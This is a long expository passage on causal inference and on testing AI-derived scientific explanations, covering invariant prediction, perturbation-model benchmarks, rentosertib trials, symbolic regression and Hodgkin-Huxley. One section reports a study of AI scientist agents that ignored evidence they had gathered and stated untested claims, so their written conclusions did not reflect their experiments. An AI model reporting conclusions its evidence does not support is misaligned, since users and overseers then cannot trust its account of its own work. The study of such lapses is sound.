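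Adding hospital C to the disease example helps. It uses the same blood test as A but serves a region where exposure varies more, with a variance of 3. Each cell of the table gives the slopes, then the variance of the errors.

| Variables used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 2 | error 4 | No |
| X₁ | 1; error 1 | 1; error 1 | 1; error 1 | Yes |
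| X₂ | 0.80; error 0.40 | 0.33; error 1.33 | 0.89; error 0.44 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.33 and 0.67; error 0.33 | 0.80 and 0.20; error 0.80 | 0.33 and 0.67; error 0.33 | No |

Only the set containing X₁ alone passes, so the procedure correctly identifies exposure as the cause. It selects the equation with X₁ alone even though the equation with both variables predicts better at every hospital.

With only hospitals A and B, the procedure would have returned no variables. The severity of the disease varies equally at both, so the empty set passes the test along with the set containing only X₁, and no variable belongs to both sets. Comparing A and B shows that the equation for X₂ is unstable, but it gives no positive evidence that exposure matters. Hospitals A and C would be enough with plenty of data. In a small study, though, slopes of 0.80 and 0.89 for X₂ might be too close to tell apart, and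 the procedure would again return no variables.

Peters and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about which interventions are useful. Changing an effect of Y can only rule that variable out as a cause, and changing a variable unrelated to all the others doesn't help. Changing one direct cause of Y can be enough to identify all of them if, among other conditions, all the other direct causes act on the one changed. Data from a single environment never identify any causes, because without a second environment for comparison, the method can't reject the empty set.

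The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The environments don't change Y directly. If doctors at hospital C graded the same illness as more severe, even the correct equation would differ there.
- No unrecorded factor affects both Y and its causes. Poverty might raise people's exposure and also make the disease worse.
- Y depends on its causes through the same linear equation everywhere, with noise from the same distribution, and Y doesn't feed back into its own causes.
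- The division into environments doesn't depend on Y or on anything Y affects. Comparing intensive care with an ordinary ward would break this rule, since doctors choose the ward by how ill the patient is.

Peters and colleagues describe extensions that relax some of these assumptions. One allows for hidden common causes, but it is much harder to compute because ordinary regression no longer gives the right coefficients. They also argue that when environments do affect Y directly, the method usually fails to find causes rather than identifying false ones. Computation also limits the method. Thirty candidate variables form more than a billion possible sets, so in practice researchers first narrow the list or assume that only a few variables are causes.

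Peters and colleagues give a real example from experiments that switched off genes in yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered cells than in normal ones, although the experiments had not targeted that gene. Once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two groups. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, but if a set of genes without it also passed the test, the procedure would report no cause.

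The same approach might have worked on the pneumonia records. If some hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care and others did not, the link between asthma and survival would have varied by hospital, and a researcher would have known not to rely on it.

### Predicting what happens to altered cells

Cell biologists can intervene on a large scale. They can turn the activity of a chosen gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes in each cell. They still can't test every combination, since 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. Several groups have therefore built foundation models for single cells, which are large neural networks first trained on gene activity in millions of cells. The papers introducing two of them, scGPT and scFoundation, reported that the models could predict the result of altering genes.

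Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. Their first test used data from an experiment in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. They trained the models further on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

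Their main baseline adds up the two separate effects. On a logarithmic scale,

predicted activity = activity with A altered + activity with B altered − normal activity.

If a gene's normal activity is 5, and altering A alone raises it to 6 and altering B alone raises it to 5.5, the baseline predicts 6.5 for altering both. It uses no data on pairs. Every model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, measured over the 1,000 most active genes.

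Two alterations interact when their combined effect differs from what their separate effects account for, so adding the separate effects can't reveal an interaction. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair of alterations and a measured gene, or about 4%. A model of how genes work together could improve on adding effects in these cases. But none of the models identified interactions better than a second baseline, which always predicts no change and so flags an interaction wherever the two separate effects add up to a large change.

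Three of the models gave the same output for most genes, whichever genes the researchers had altered. Such a model is not useful for predicting what would have happened under a different alteration, even if its average error is small.

The second test concerned single genes that nobody had altered in the training data. The simplest baseline predicts the average of all the altered cells in training, whatever the new gene is. No neural network consistently beat either this average or a simple linear model. The method that consistently performed best was a linear model that had also learned from gene alterations in a different cell line. Learning from the large collections of cells gave only a small benefit over starting from random numbers. These results would be expected if the models had too little information about interventions, but the comparison doesn't prove that this was the reason.

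Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' creators to check their code, which makes it less likely that they misused the models. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and did not remove experiments in which the alteration might not have changed its target gene.

### The dispute over scores

Other researchers replied that the scores were at fault. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used simulations and two real datasets to show that common scores can reward a model for predicting the same average response whichever gene is altered. One such score, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed changes from untreated cells. It can reward this prediction because altered cells often differ from untreated ones in ways unrelated to which gene was altered, perhaps because the procedure stresses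 them.

Suppose the standard deviation of this shared change across genes is twice that of the specific effect of an alteration, and the two are uncorrelated. A model that predicts only the shared change will then have a correlation of 2/√5, or 0.89, with the true result. That correlation looks excellent, but the model's prediction contains no information about which gene the researchers altered.

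Slides from EMBL (2025), Huber's institute, describe two remedies. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues propose measuring changes from the average altered cell instead of the untreated one, so that the score leaves out the change altered cells have in common. They found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. Miller and colleagues prefer scores that clearly separate a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* reports that the neural networks do beat the baselines on such scores, and attributes the earlier failures largely to the scores used.

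Results from 2026 have not settled the matter. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) confirms that adding the separate effects still gives the lowest error for pairs when researchers average over cells. But the same baseline predicts individual cells poorly, as does GEARS, one of the networks in the original comparison. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), models trained on three cell lines had to predict the effects of altering genes in a fourth. The best neural network had a Pearson delta of 0.460. A baseline that averaged known responses scored higher than every trained model, reaching at least 0.7 for 59% of the alterations, because most effects carry over between cell lines. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the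 jury is still out" and advises researchers to choose scores that suit the intended use.

That advice fits the rule for choosing an experiment. If a biologist wants to know which gene to alter, a score that mostly reflects changes common to all alterations is a poor test, because competing models agree about those changes. Predicting better than the average altered cell does is a sensible minimum, since it shows, as *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) puts it, that a model "captures perturbation-specific information". The interactions are a harder test because the simple rule fails to predict them.

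Posner and colleagues cite the original benchmark as evidence that these foundation models don't capture the causes of gene regulation, and it does support that for the models it covered. But the rule of adding two effects predicted the experiments best, and it doesn't contain any account of how genes regulate one another either. So a low error on interventions is only weak evidence for a claim about the mechanism.

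### A drug as an intervention

A treatment trial tests a proposed cause in people. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis progressively scars the lungs, and no existing drug reverses it. Researchers using an AI system to look for proteins worth blocking picked out TNIK, an enzyme nobody had targeted for this disease. They then used AI to design a molecule that blocks it, now called rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a candidate drug. The molecule reduced scarring in animals and then went into a first safety trial in 78 healthy people.

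Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report the first trial in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

| Group | Patients | Patients with at least one adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% |
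| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% |
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% |

The trial's main purpose was to measure safety, and the rates in the table were similar enough for Xu and colleagues to call the drug safe and well tolerated. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

The evidence of benefit comes from forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml when calculated from the two group intervals, so the result is encouraging but compatible with no benefit. It is also the result for one of three doses on one of several secondary measures, which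 makes a chance difference more likely.

Insilico Medicine (2026), the drug's developer, announced on September 9, 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a larger trial. The trial is in phase 3, the stage that normally comes before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls it the first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI.

If the phase 3 trial finds a clear benefit, random assignment will make it hard to attribute the benefit to anything but the drug. That would support the claim that blocking TNIK slows the disease in a way that no correlation in patients' tissue could. But a drug can affect more than one protein. HCPLive (2026) describes a trial of another drug, pamufetinib, in which lung capacity changed unfavourably. The investigators attributed this partly to the drug's effects on three proteins it was not meant to block. An unintended effect could equally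 help patients, and the benefit could then be wrongly attributed to blocking the intended target.

Other experiments could separate these possibilities.

| Account | Rentosertib in patients | An unrelated molecule that blocks TNIK | Rentosertib in animals without TNIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking TNIK slows the disease | Benefit | Benefit | No benefit |
| Rentosertib works through another protein | Benefit | No benefit | Benefit |

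A trial against placebo fills in only the first column, where the two accounts predict the same result, however many patients it recruits. The other two columns can help tell the accounts apart, but each has a weakness. An unrelated molecule will have side effects of its own, and animals without TNIK may develop so little scarring that there is nothing for the drug to treat. Confirming that rentosertib binds to TNIK in patients' lungs would also help, but it wouldn't show that the binding produces the benefit.

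Even if TNIK is the right target, the reason may differ from the one the researchers had in mind. Rentosertib reduced both scarring and inflammation in animals, and either effect might improve breathing. A benefit also would not show that TNIK starts the disease, since blocking a later step could slow the scarring whatever set it off. A failed trial would be just as hard to interpret, because TNIK might be the wrong target, the dose might be too low, or the patients' lungs might already be too scarred for any drug of this kind to help.

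## Reading an explanation out of a fitted model

A trial of rentosertib could show that the drug works without showing why. AI systems now produce candidate explanations in three forms: a formula, an account of what a trained model relies on, and a written argument. Each can look convincing when it is wrong, so it still has to be tested.

### Formulas

In symbolic regression, the researcher supplies the variables and a list of permitted operations, such as multiplication and sine, and a program searches for a formula that fits the data, without a form fixed in advance. The widely used program PySR stores each formula as a tree, so 9.8 × t is a multiplication with two branches, 9.8 and t, as *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes. PySR alters branches at random and keeps the formulas that do best. Between rounds, it also simplifies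 the formulas and tunes their constants, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023).

Longer formulas usually fit better but risk overfitting, so the program has to balance accuracy against length. Suppose a researcher drops a ball and measures its speed for the first 1.5 seconds, with typical errors of 0.1 metres per second. Air resistance grows with the square of the speed, and the ball's speed would eventually level off at 20 metres per second. The correct formula is 20 tanh(0.49t), where t is the time in seconds and the function tanh starts out as a straight line and levels off at 1. The table compares this formula with three others. A formula's length is the total number of constants, variables and operations in it.

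| Formula for the speed | Length | Mean squared error, first 1.5 s | Speed at 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.88t | 3 | 0.114 | 62.2 |
| 15.4 sin(0.632t) | 6 | 0.010 | −14.8 |
| 20 tanh(0.49t) | 6 | 0.010 | 20.0 |
| 9.8t/√(1 + 0.165t²) | 12 | 0.010 | 22.8 |

The last three formulas fit equally well because their curves have nearly the same shape at first, and the measurements stop before the curves diverge. Preferring shorter formulas rules out the square-root formula but not the sine formula, which predicts that the ball will rise again after five seconds. If the researcher had left tanh off the list of operations, the sine formula would have been chosen.

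Programs like PySR return a list called the Pareto front, which contains the formulas that no other candidate beats on both length and accuracy. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) points out that the front doesn't show which formula to choose, and that a random search may miss the best ones. *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) uses a common rule, which is to pick the formula with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added length. Going from the straight line to either the tanh formula or the sine scores ln(0.114/0.010)/3, or about 0.8.

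The rule for choosing among fitted formulas can greatly affect which one is selected. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) fitted formulas to a model of how hydrogen gas absorbs light from distant quasars, one for each of 11 input parameters. One rule selected the most accurate formula, and another selected the simplest formula whose error was within 10% of the lowest. At one cosmic epoch, the two rules selected different formulas for eight of the 11 parameters. But under both rules, the same parameters had a formula that reproduced how the model responds to small changes in the input. The slope within the fitted range can therefore be much more certain than the form of the equation.

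Researchers can do several checks before they run a new experiment. The easiest is to see whether the units balance. A formula that adds a speed to a time is wrong. But a fitted constant can have whatever units are needed, so this check rules out little unless the inputs include the relevant physical quantities. If the inputs also include the acceleration of gravity, g, and the final speed, V, the correct formula becomes V tanh(gt/V), which needs no fitted constants. The sine formula can also be written with balanced units, but it needs two fitted numbers.

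Limiting cases are often more useful. A ball that has just been released should accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and every formula except the straight line gives a value close to that. After a long time, the ball should settle at the speed at which air resistance equals its weight. The sine formula never settles, and the square-root formula settles at 24 metres per second instead of 20. A researcher could detect that error by measuring the final speed separately.

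Resampling shows how much the result depends on noise in the measurements. The researcher repeatedly draws a new dataset at random from the original measurements, allowing repeats, reruns the whole search on it, and counts how often the search returns each form. In the ball example, the search would return the sine formula in some runs and the tanh formula in others, a sign that the data don't determine which is right.

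Many studies instead rerun the search on the same data with different random numbers, which tests only whether the result depends on those numbers. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026) ran its search ten times and warns against treating a single formula as a unique law. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), four terms appeared in 84–100% of runs on simulated lung cancer data, and all four were in the equations used to simulate the data. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) also favoured forms that recurred across 25 runs. Recurrence is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it doesn't show that a formula is correct, since a search without tanh would return the sine every time.

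The strictest of these checks is to test the formula outside the fitted range, because that is where the predictions of rival formulas diverge. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats a low error there as a practical sign that a program has found the right relation. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) point out in *ERBench* that data outside the fitted range are often hard to get, so they test programs by whether they recover known formulas. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) found that noise can keep even the true equation from reaching an R² of 1, so a perfect fit is the wrong thing to look for. Only one of the programs it compared recovered any of the first-principles equations, and that program recovered just one.

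### Unexpected forces in a dusty plasma

A fitted function is easier to interpret if it has a physical meaning before the fitting starts. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025 under a new title) applies this approach to a dusty plasma, a gas of ions and electrons with small solid particles floating in it. In five experiments, the researchers at Emory University suspended 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, above an electrode and tracked their movements.

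They assumed Newton's second law and divided each particle's horizontal acceleration into contributions from other particles, the surroundings and gas drag. A separate neural network learned each contribution from only the inputs that contribution could depend on. For example, the network for forces between particles received the horizontal distance between two particles, their heights and a stand-in for their sizes, but not the pair's horizontal position.

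Lemos and colleagues had required the two forces in each pair of planets to be equal and opposite. Yu and colleagues did not, and the forces turned out to be unequal. When one of two nearly identical particles was slightly higher, the force on it was about twice the force on the lower one at close range. With a larger height difference, the upper particle attracted the lower one. Theory had predicted this. Ions streaming down past a particle leave a positively charged wake beneath it, which attracts the negatively charged particles below. (Newton's third law still holds once the ions are included.)

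Two other results were unexpected. For particles at the same height, Yu and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the force their network had learned:

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ),

where ρ is the distance between the particles, A depends on their charges, and λ, the screening length, sets how quickly the plasma weakens the force. Physicists usually assume that λ depends only on the plasma, but here it was longer for larger particles. The simplest theory also makes a particle's charge proportional to the cube root of its mass, so that doubling the diameter doubles the charge. The fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 instead of staying at one third, and it rose with the gas pressure. At 0.80, doubling the diameter multiplies the charge by 5.3.

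The networks predicted accelerations with an R² above 0.99 in recordings kept out of training. As Yu and colleagues note, this tests only the total force, because errors in the separate parts could cancel. They therefore estimated each particle's mass in two ways. The first uses drag, which depends on the particle's diameter. At a pressure of 1 pascal, a drag coefficient of 0.953 per second means a diameter of 12.8 micrometres and a mass of about 1.7 billionths of a gram. The second uses the forces between particles, since equal and opposite forces accelerate a lighter particle more. The two estimates, which came from different networks, agreed.

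The researchers also tested the method on simulated particles that obeyed the standard rules. It recovered the masses and charges well, so it probably didn't produce the strange charges. But adding wakes to the simulation reduced the estimated screening length by 35%, and the formula containing that constant is a visibly imperfect fit to the force. The result for charge is therefore stronger than the one for screening length. Yu and colleagues have found a new regularity but can't yet explain why the charges depart from theory.

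### What a trained model relies on

Most neural networks have no parts with a meaning fixed in advance. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the mathematics grades of Portuguese students. A simple equation predicts a grade of 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is how far the student's grade in Portuguese is above average. A student with an average grade in Portuguese has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and the prediction is 0.77 higher for each extra point in Portuguese. A neural network given more information about the students cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights stands for anything about students.

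Researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which describe what a trained model relies on. One popular kind, the SHAP value, divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts an average five-year disease risk of 5%, but 15% for a smoker with a high level of the blood protein M. If the model has only this person's level of M, it predicts 9%, and if it knows only that they smoke, it predicts 8%. Adding M first raises the predicted risk by 4 percentage points, and adding it after smoking raises it by 7. The SHAP value is the average over all possible orders, so M gets 5.5 of the 10 points above average and smoking gets 4.5.

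These numbers describe the model. M can still get 5.5 points even if lowering M would help nobody. Mengaldo (2024) warns in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* that post-hoc methods can also be unreliable and give more than one explanation for the same output. Mengaldo hopes that scientists will make discoveries by investigating cases where a model relies on something they didn't expect. But this proposal assumes that the model has learned causes, and scientists usually need to find out whether it has.

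### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better methods would not remove this difficulty. They call a model reliable if its outputs match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither property concerns how the system being modeled works, so they argue that even perfect scores on both would not justify a claim about how it works.

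DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Maps of the areas most important to the networks' output showed that they relied partly on the markers that label left and right. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps correctly showed what the networks used. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. But the maps highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of disease, and only someone who knew how the images had been collected could tell the two apart.

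In the second case, the false clue works everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones for an X-ray. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease will give the same outputs at every hospital, so testing at more hospitals can't distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture could distinguish them, but someone has to create that case deliberately.

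The third case is a model that gives the correct output for every possible input. Two such models can reach the same outputs by different steps, so a faithful account of one may describe steps that the real system doesn't take.

One reply is to build the system's structure into the model, as Yu and colleagues did. Oh and Jin answer that the structure then comes from the researchers' assumptions. Yu and colleagues did assume the division into three forces, which gave the networks' outputs a physical meaning, but the surprisingly steep rise of charge with mass came from the data. They still needed an established law of drag to check that the separate forces were right, which supports Oh and Jin's view that some of the evidence has to come from outside the model.

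Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a way something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it does. Oh and Jin accept that a post-hoc explanation can contribute to a how-possibly explanation if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-known systems, or can be tested.

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to emphasise the link between a model and its target. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. To find out whether they do, researchers had to study how people choose where to live rather than track individual coins more closely.

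Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than a model's opacity does. A network that recognises melanoma in photographs can help explain why a doctor should examine a mole, because dermatologists already know how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. An equally opaque network sorted dating-site photographs by sexual orientation. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network had also picked up differences in grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with that theory.

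Sullivan is right that opacity is not the root of the problem, since the readable equation that left out x₂ also gave the wrong effect for x₁. Like Oh and Jin, Sullivan requires evidence from outside the model, but is more optimistic that even an opaque model can explain a phenomenon once researchers have established the link between the two.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Jensen regards them as phenomenological models, which summarise real dependencies without giving their causal mechanism. The pneumonia model fits this description well, because it captured a real pattern among asthma patients but not the reason for it. Sullivan could answer that a link has to connect the causes as well as the pattern, which would make the disagreement partly about words.

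### Protein features and gene networks

Posner and colleagues contrast two attempts to find biology inside trained networks. In the successful one, *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, the network that fills in hidden amino acids. Each layer of this version represents an amino acid with 320 numbers. Because a single number often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 320 numbers as about 10,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compared where each feature was active with a database in which biologists have marked binding sites and other protein regions.

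Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched these annotations, and they covered up to 143 of the 433 kinds tested. At most 46 of the original numbers in a layer matched, covering 15 kinds. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights, they found no matches to such regions, so the matches depended on what the network had learned. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a larger version of ESM-2 and found matches for more kinds, 233 of 476.

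The matching rule was generous. One feature marked only two amino acids in an enzyme region hundreds of amino acids long, but counted as finding the whole region because it marked those two every time. The results are still good evidence that ESM-2 learned to locate binding sites without anyone labelling them, but not that it learned why molecules bind there. Simon and Zou cite evidence that such networks mainly store patterns of amino acids that evolve together.

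Reading an explanation out of a model worked less well for single cells. Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity, uses attention weights, which control how much its representation of one gene draws on that of another. Some researchers have taken a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, using experiments that turned down one gene at a time. If the weights reflect regulation, they should predict which genes then change in activity. The table gives the AUC of these predictions for two types of cell.

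| Score used to pick out the genes | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies between cells | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The score in the last row does not depend on which gene the experimenters turned down. It does best because some genes change easily in any experiment. Adding attention weights to simple measures like this one did not improve the predictions. Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention units that best matched known regulation in the leukaemia cells, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Switching off 20 random units, however, caused a small but clear loss.

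Attention beat correlation in the retinal cells, so we can't say that it only reflects which genes are active together. The evidence more firmly supports the conclusion that attention added nothing useful about which genes respond to which. Kendiukhov also found that the weights partly matched known biology, including protein interactions and gene regulation. A comparison with existing annotations, like Simon and Zou's, would therefore have looked encouraging, and the problem appeared only in the tests against experiments.

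### Explanations written by language models

Language models now write explanations for many kinds of results, including the features inside other networks. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents have described all 16,384 features of a newer protein model. Simon and Zou tested such descriptions by using them to predict how strongly a feature would respond to other proteins. Without a test of this kind, a reader can judge only the quality of the writing, and a language model can write equally fluent reasons for true and false results.

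An AI agent that runs its own experiments could do better, because it has evidence to draw on. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents use that evidence, testing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains. Many tasks came from chemistry, such as identifying dissolved metals by adding reagents, while others involved simulations or electrical circuits. The researchers labelled each step in a sample of runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) by its role, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and traced which steps drew on which.

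| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and then ignored it | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

A run counted in the first row if it had even one lapse, and some lapses matter little. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine procedures (82% of runs), where a result may need no response, but they also ignored it in 60% of the runs that required them to form and test hypotheses. Showing an agent the first steps of a successful run helped with routine work, but on the harder chemistry tasks only a nearly complete solution helped.

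Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, did the labelling. Its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time in a check on 25 runs, so using it probably didn't distort the results much. Ríos-García and colleagues give no rates for human scientists, who also ignore evidence at times. Their results are still a good reason not to treat an agent's written conclusion as a summary of what it found. A reader has to compare the conclusion with the log of the experiments.

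The three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer work gives mixed results. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work never explicitly revised a belief. When a protocol required it to record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs, it revised its beliefs in every task, both up and down. But the agent chose its own confidence numbers, so the record doesn't show that it revised them by the right amount. Among the newest models, even GPT-6 Astra usually failed to find an altered physical law and support it with experiments in Yang and colleagues' simulated rooms. That result can't be compared directly with the figures in the table, but it suggests that the problem persists.

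A cheap way to test a written explanation is to ask for an explanation of the opposite result:

1. Start two new conversations with the language model, neither with any record of the project.
2. Describe the study in the same words in both, but reverse the result in one of them.
3. Ask each time for an explanation, and for something else that should be true if the explanation is right.
4. Give both answers to a specialist who doesn't know the real result, and ask which is more convincing.

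For the blood marker, the model might write that patients have more M because damaged tissue leaks it into the blood. Given the reverse result, it might write that they have less M because damaged tissue makes less of it. If the specialist can't choose between them, the explanation adds no support to the finding. Suppose a model can write a convincing explanation for 90% of true results and 85% of false ones. A reader who gave a result a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only 51% after reading a convincing explanation.

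This suggested check is not an established test. It works best on unpublished results, because a model trained on text about the real result may explain it better for that reason alone. Even if the real explanation does clearly better, it could still be false, but researchers can test the extra consequences from step 3.

The dusty plasma shows why the reversed result is worth considering. The power relating charge to mass rises with pressure, up to 0.80. Yu and colleagues worked out that collisions between ions and gas atoms should reduce the charge on larger particles, which would push the power below one third. Someone who hadn't worked out the direction of the effect could note that collisions are more frequent at higher pressure and use that to explain either a rise or a fall in the power.

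## Checking the model's parts against the system's parts

In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver argues that a model can reproduce everything a system does and still not explain how the system does it. His example is a pair of rulers marked with logarithmic scales, which a person can use to multiply. To multiply 2 by 3, the person lays the length for 2 (log 2 = 0.301) end to end with the length for 3 (log 3 = 0.477) and reads off the number at 0.778, which is 6. A schoolchild gets the same answers, but nobody thinks the child multiplies by adding lengths.

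Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this argument into a two-part requirement. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to the components, activities or organisation of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. They argue that a model that fails this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon. They proposed the requirement for neuroscience, and the case philosophers have debated most is a set of equations for the nerve impulse.

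### The nerve impulse in 1952

Nerve cells send signals along fibres called axons. At rest, the voltage inside an axon is about 65 millivolts (mV) lower than outside. During an impulse, it jumps by about 100 mV and returns within a few thousandths of a second. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, worked out the equations for this change using the squid's giant axon, which is about half a millimetre thick.

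They used an electronic circuit called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level while they measured the current through the membrane. A raised voltage produced a brief inward current and then a lasting outward one. The inward current disappeared when they replaced the sodium outside the axon with an ion that couldn't cross the membrane. They concluded that sodium carries the inward current and potassium the outward one, and wrote the total as

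I = C × dV/dt + gK × n⁴ × (V − VK) + gNa × m³h × (V − VNa) + gL × (V − VL).

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the last is a small leak. In the potassium term, gK is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for potassium (how easily the ions cross), and VK is the voltage at which no net potassium flows. The sodium term works the same way. The variables n, m and h run from 0 to 1 and set the share of each conductance that is available at a given moment. Each follows a simple rule, which for n is

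dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where α and β depend only on the voltage.

In one axon at rest, α was 0.21 and β was 0.70 per millisecond, so n settled at α/(α + β), or 0.23. Raising the voltage by 25 mV changed α to 0.90 and β to 0.43, and n then rose towards 0.68.

| Time after the voltage rises | n | Share of the potassium conductance available (n⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.23 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 ms | 0.36 | 1.6% |
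| 0.75 ms | 0.51 | 6.9% |
| 3 ms | 0.67 | 20% |

The measured conductance rose slowly at first and then faster. The variable n rises fastest at the beginning, so Hodgkin and Huxley raised it to the fourth power to reproduce the slow start. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

Hodgkin and Huxley took every constant from the voltage-clamp records and then solved the equations for an axon whose voltage was free to change. They found the impulse's speed by trying values until the calculated voltage returned to rest, since a wrong value sent it towards plus or minus infinity. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed in the same fibre was 21.2. The equations also gave the impulse's height and shape, the short period afterwards when the axon can't fire again, and the impulse that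 can follow when an inward current is switched off. But they overestimated the exchange of potassium, for which Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation.

These predictions were novel and differed in kind from the data behind them. Hodgkin and Huxley still warned readers not to take the agreement as evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the conductances change. They had suggested a physical interpretation, in which potassium crosses the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position, and n is the probability that any one particle is in that position. But they thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse just as well.

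### What the discovery of channels added

Hodgkin and Huxley were more confident about one component. The sodium conductance grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 4 mV. A particle with a single electronic charge would need about 25 mV for the same increase, so whatever controlled the conductance had to behave as if it carried about six charges. Moving charges produce their own current, but Hodgkin and Huxley had not seen one, so they reasoned that it could be no more than a few per cent of the sodium current.

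About twenty years later, researchers recorded this current, and it was about 2% of the sodium peak, according to Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini (2025), in *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*. (Later estimates put the charge at ten or more, not six.)

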